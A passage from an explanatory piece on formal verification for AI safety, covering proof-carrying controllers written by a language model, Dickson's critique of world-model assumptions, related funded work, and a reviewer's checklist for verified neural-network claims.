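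In the proposal, a powerful language model could write a small controller together with its proof, and a simple checker would accept or reject them. This doesn't depend on proofs about the language model's internals. Users wouldn't have to trust the model, for the same reason they don't have to trust a buggy proof search in Rocq.

Critics mostly attack the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is too complex and too poorly measured for proofs to give strong guarantees against threats such as engineered viruses. In the car's argument, his objection applies to lines 1 to 3, which better certificates would not address. Supporters can answer that engineers already certify aircraft with imperfect models, and that a stated assumption is easier to challenge and monitor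 than an unstated one. That answer is convincing for wind but much less so for biology, where nobody can yet state an equivalent of "at most 1 per step".

The systems people have built since are closer to the car than to a general AI. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple has directed a programme on such guarantees, helped to fund Komendantskaya's work on proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code. The full soundness proof of the Imandra checker followed in 2025, and Vehicle's vancomycin proof, which uses a single equation as its world model, followed in 2026.

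### A reviewer's checklist

1. Write down every condition in the top claim, and ask whether the system's real use meets it.
2. Find the theorem that names the trained network. A theorem about every controller that satisfies ψ is only half of the argument.
3. List that theorem's axioms with the assistant's own command, and read the definitions they use.
4. Ask for proofs of any axioms that the assistant could prove itself, such as 0 < 4.5.
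5. Compare the original verification command with the exported file, including the parameters, the tool's version and the network's hash.
6. Ask the team to give the verifier a property that they know is false. It should return SAT.
7. Ask how many networks failed before this one passed, and by how much this one passes.
8. If the case relies on two verifiers, find out which code, methods and files they share.
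9. If it relies on a certificate, find out which program built the query, and confirm that the checker accepted every leaf without a tolerance.
10. Check which arithmetic the device uses, and whether the verifier's bound leaves room for a proved rounding error.
11. Compare the hash of the installed program with the build record.
12. For each physical limit, ask what evidence supports it and what the system does when reality exceeds it.
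13. Ask which lines of the argument the team will redo after retraining, a new compiler, a new chip or a new route.
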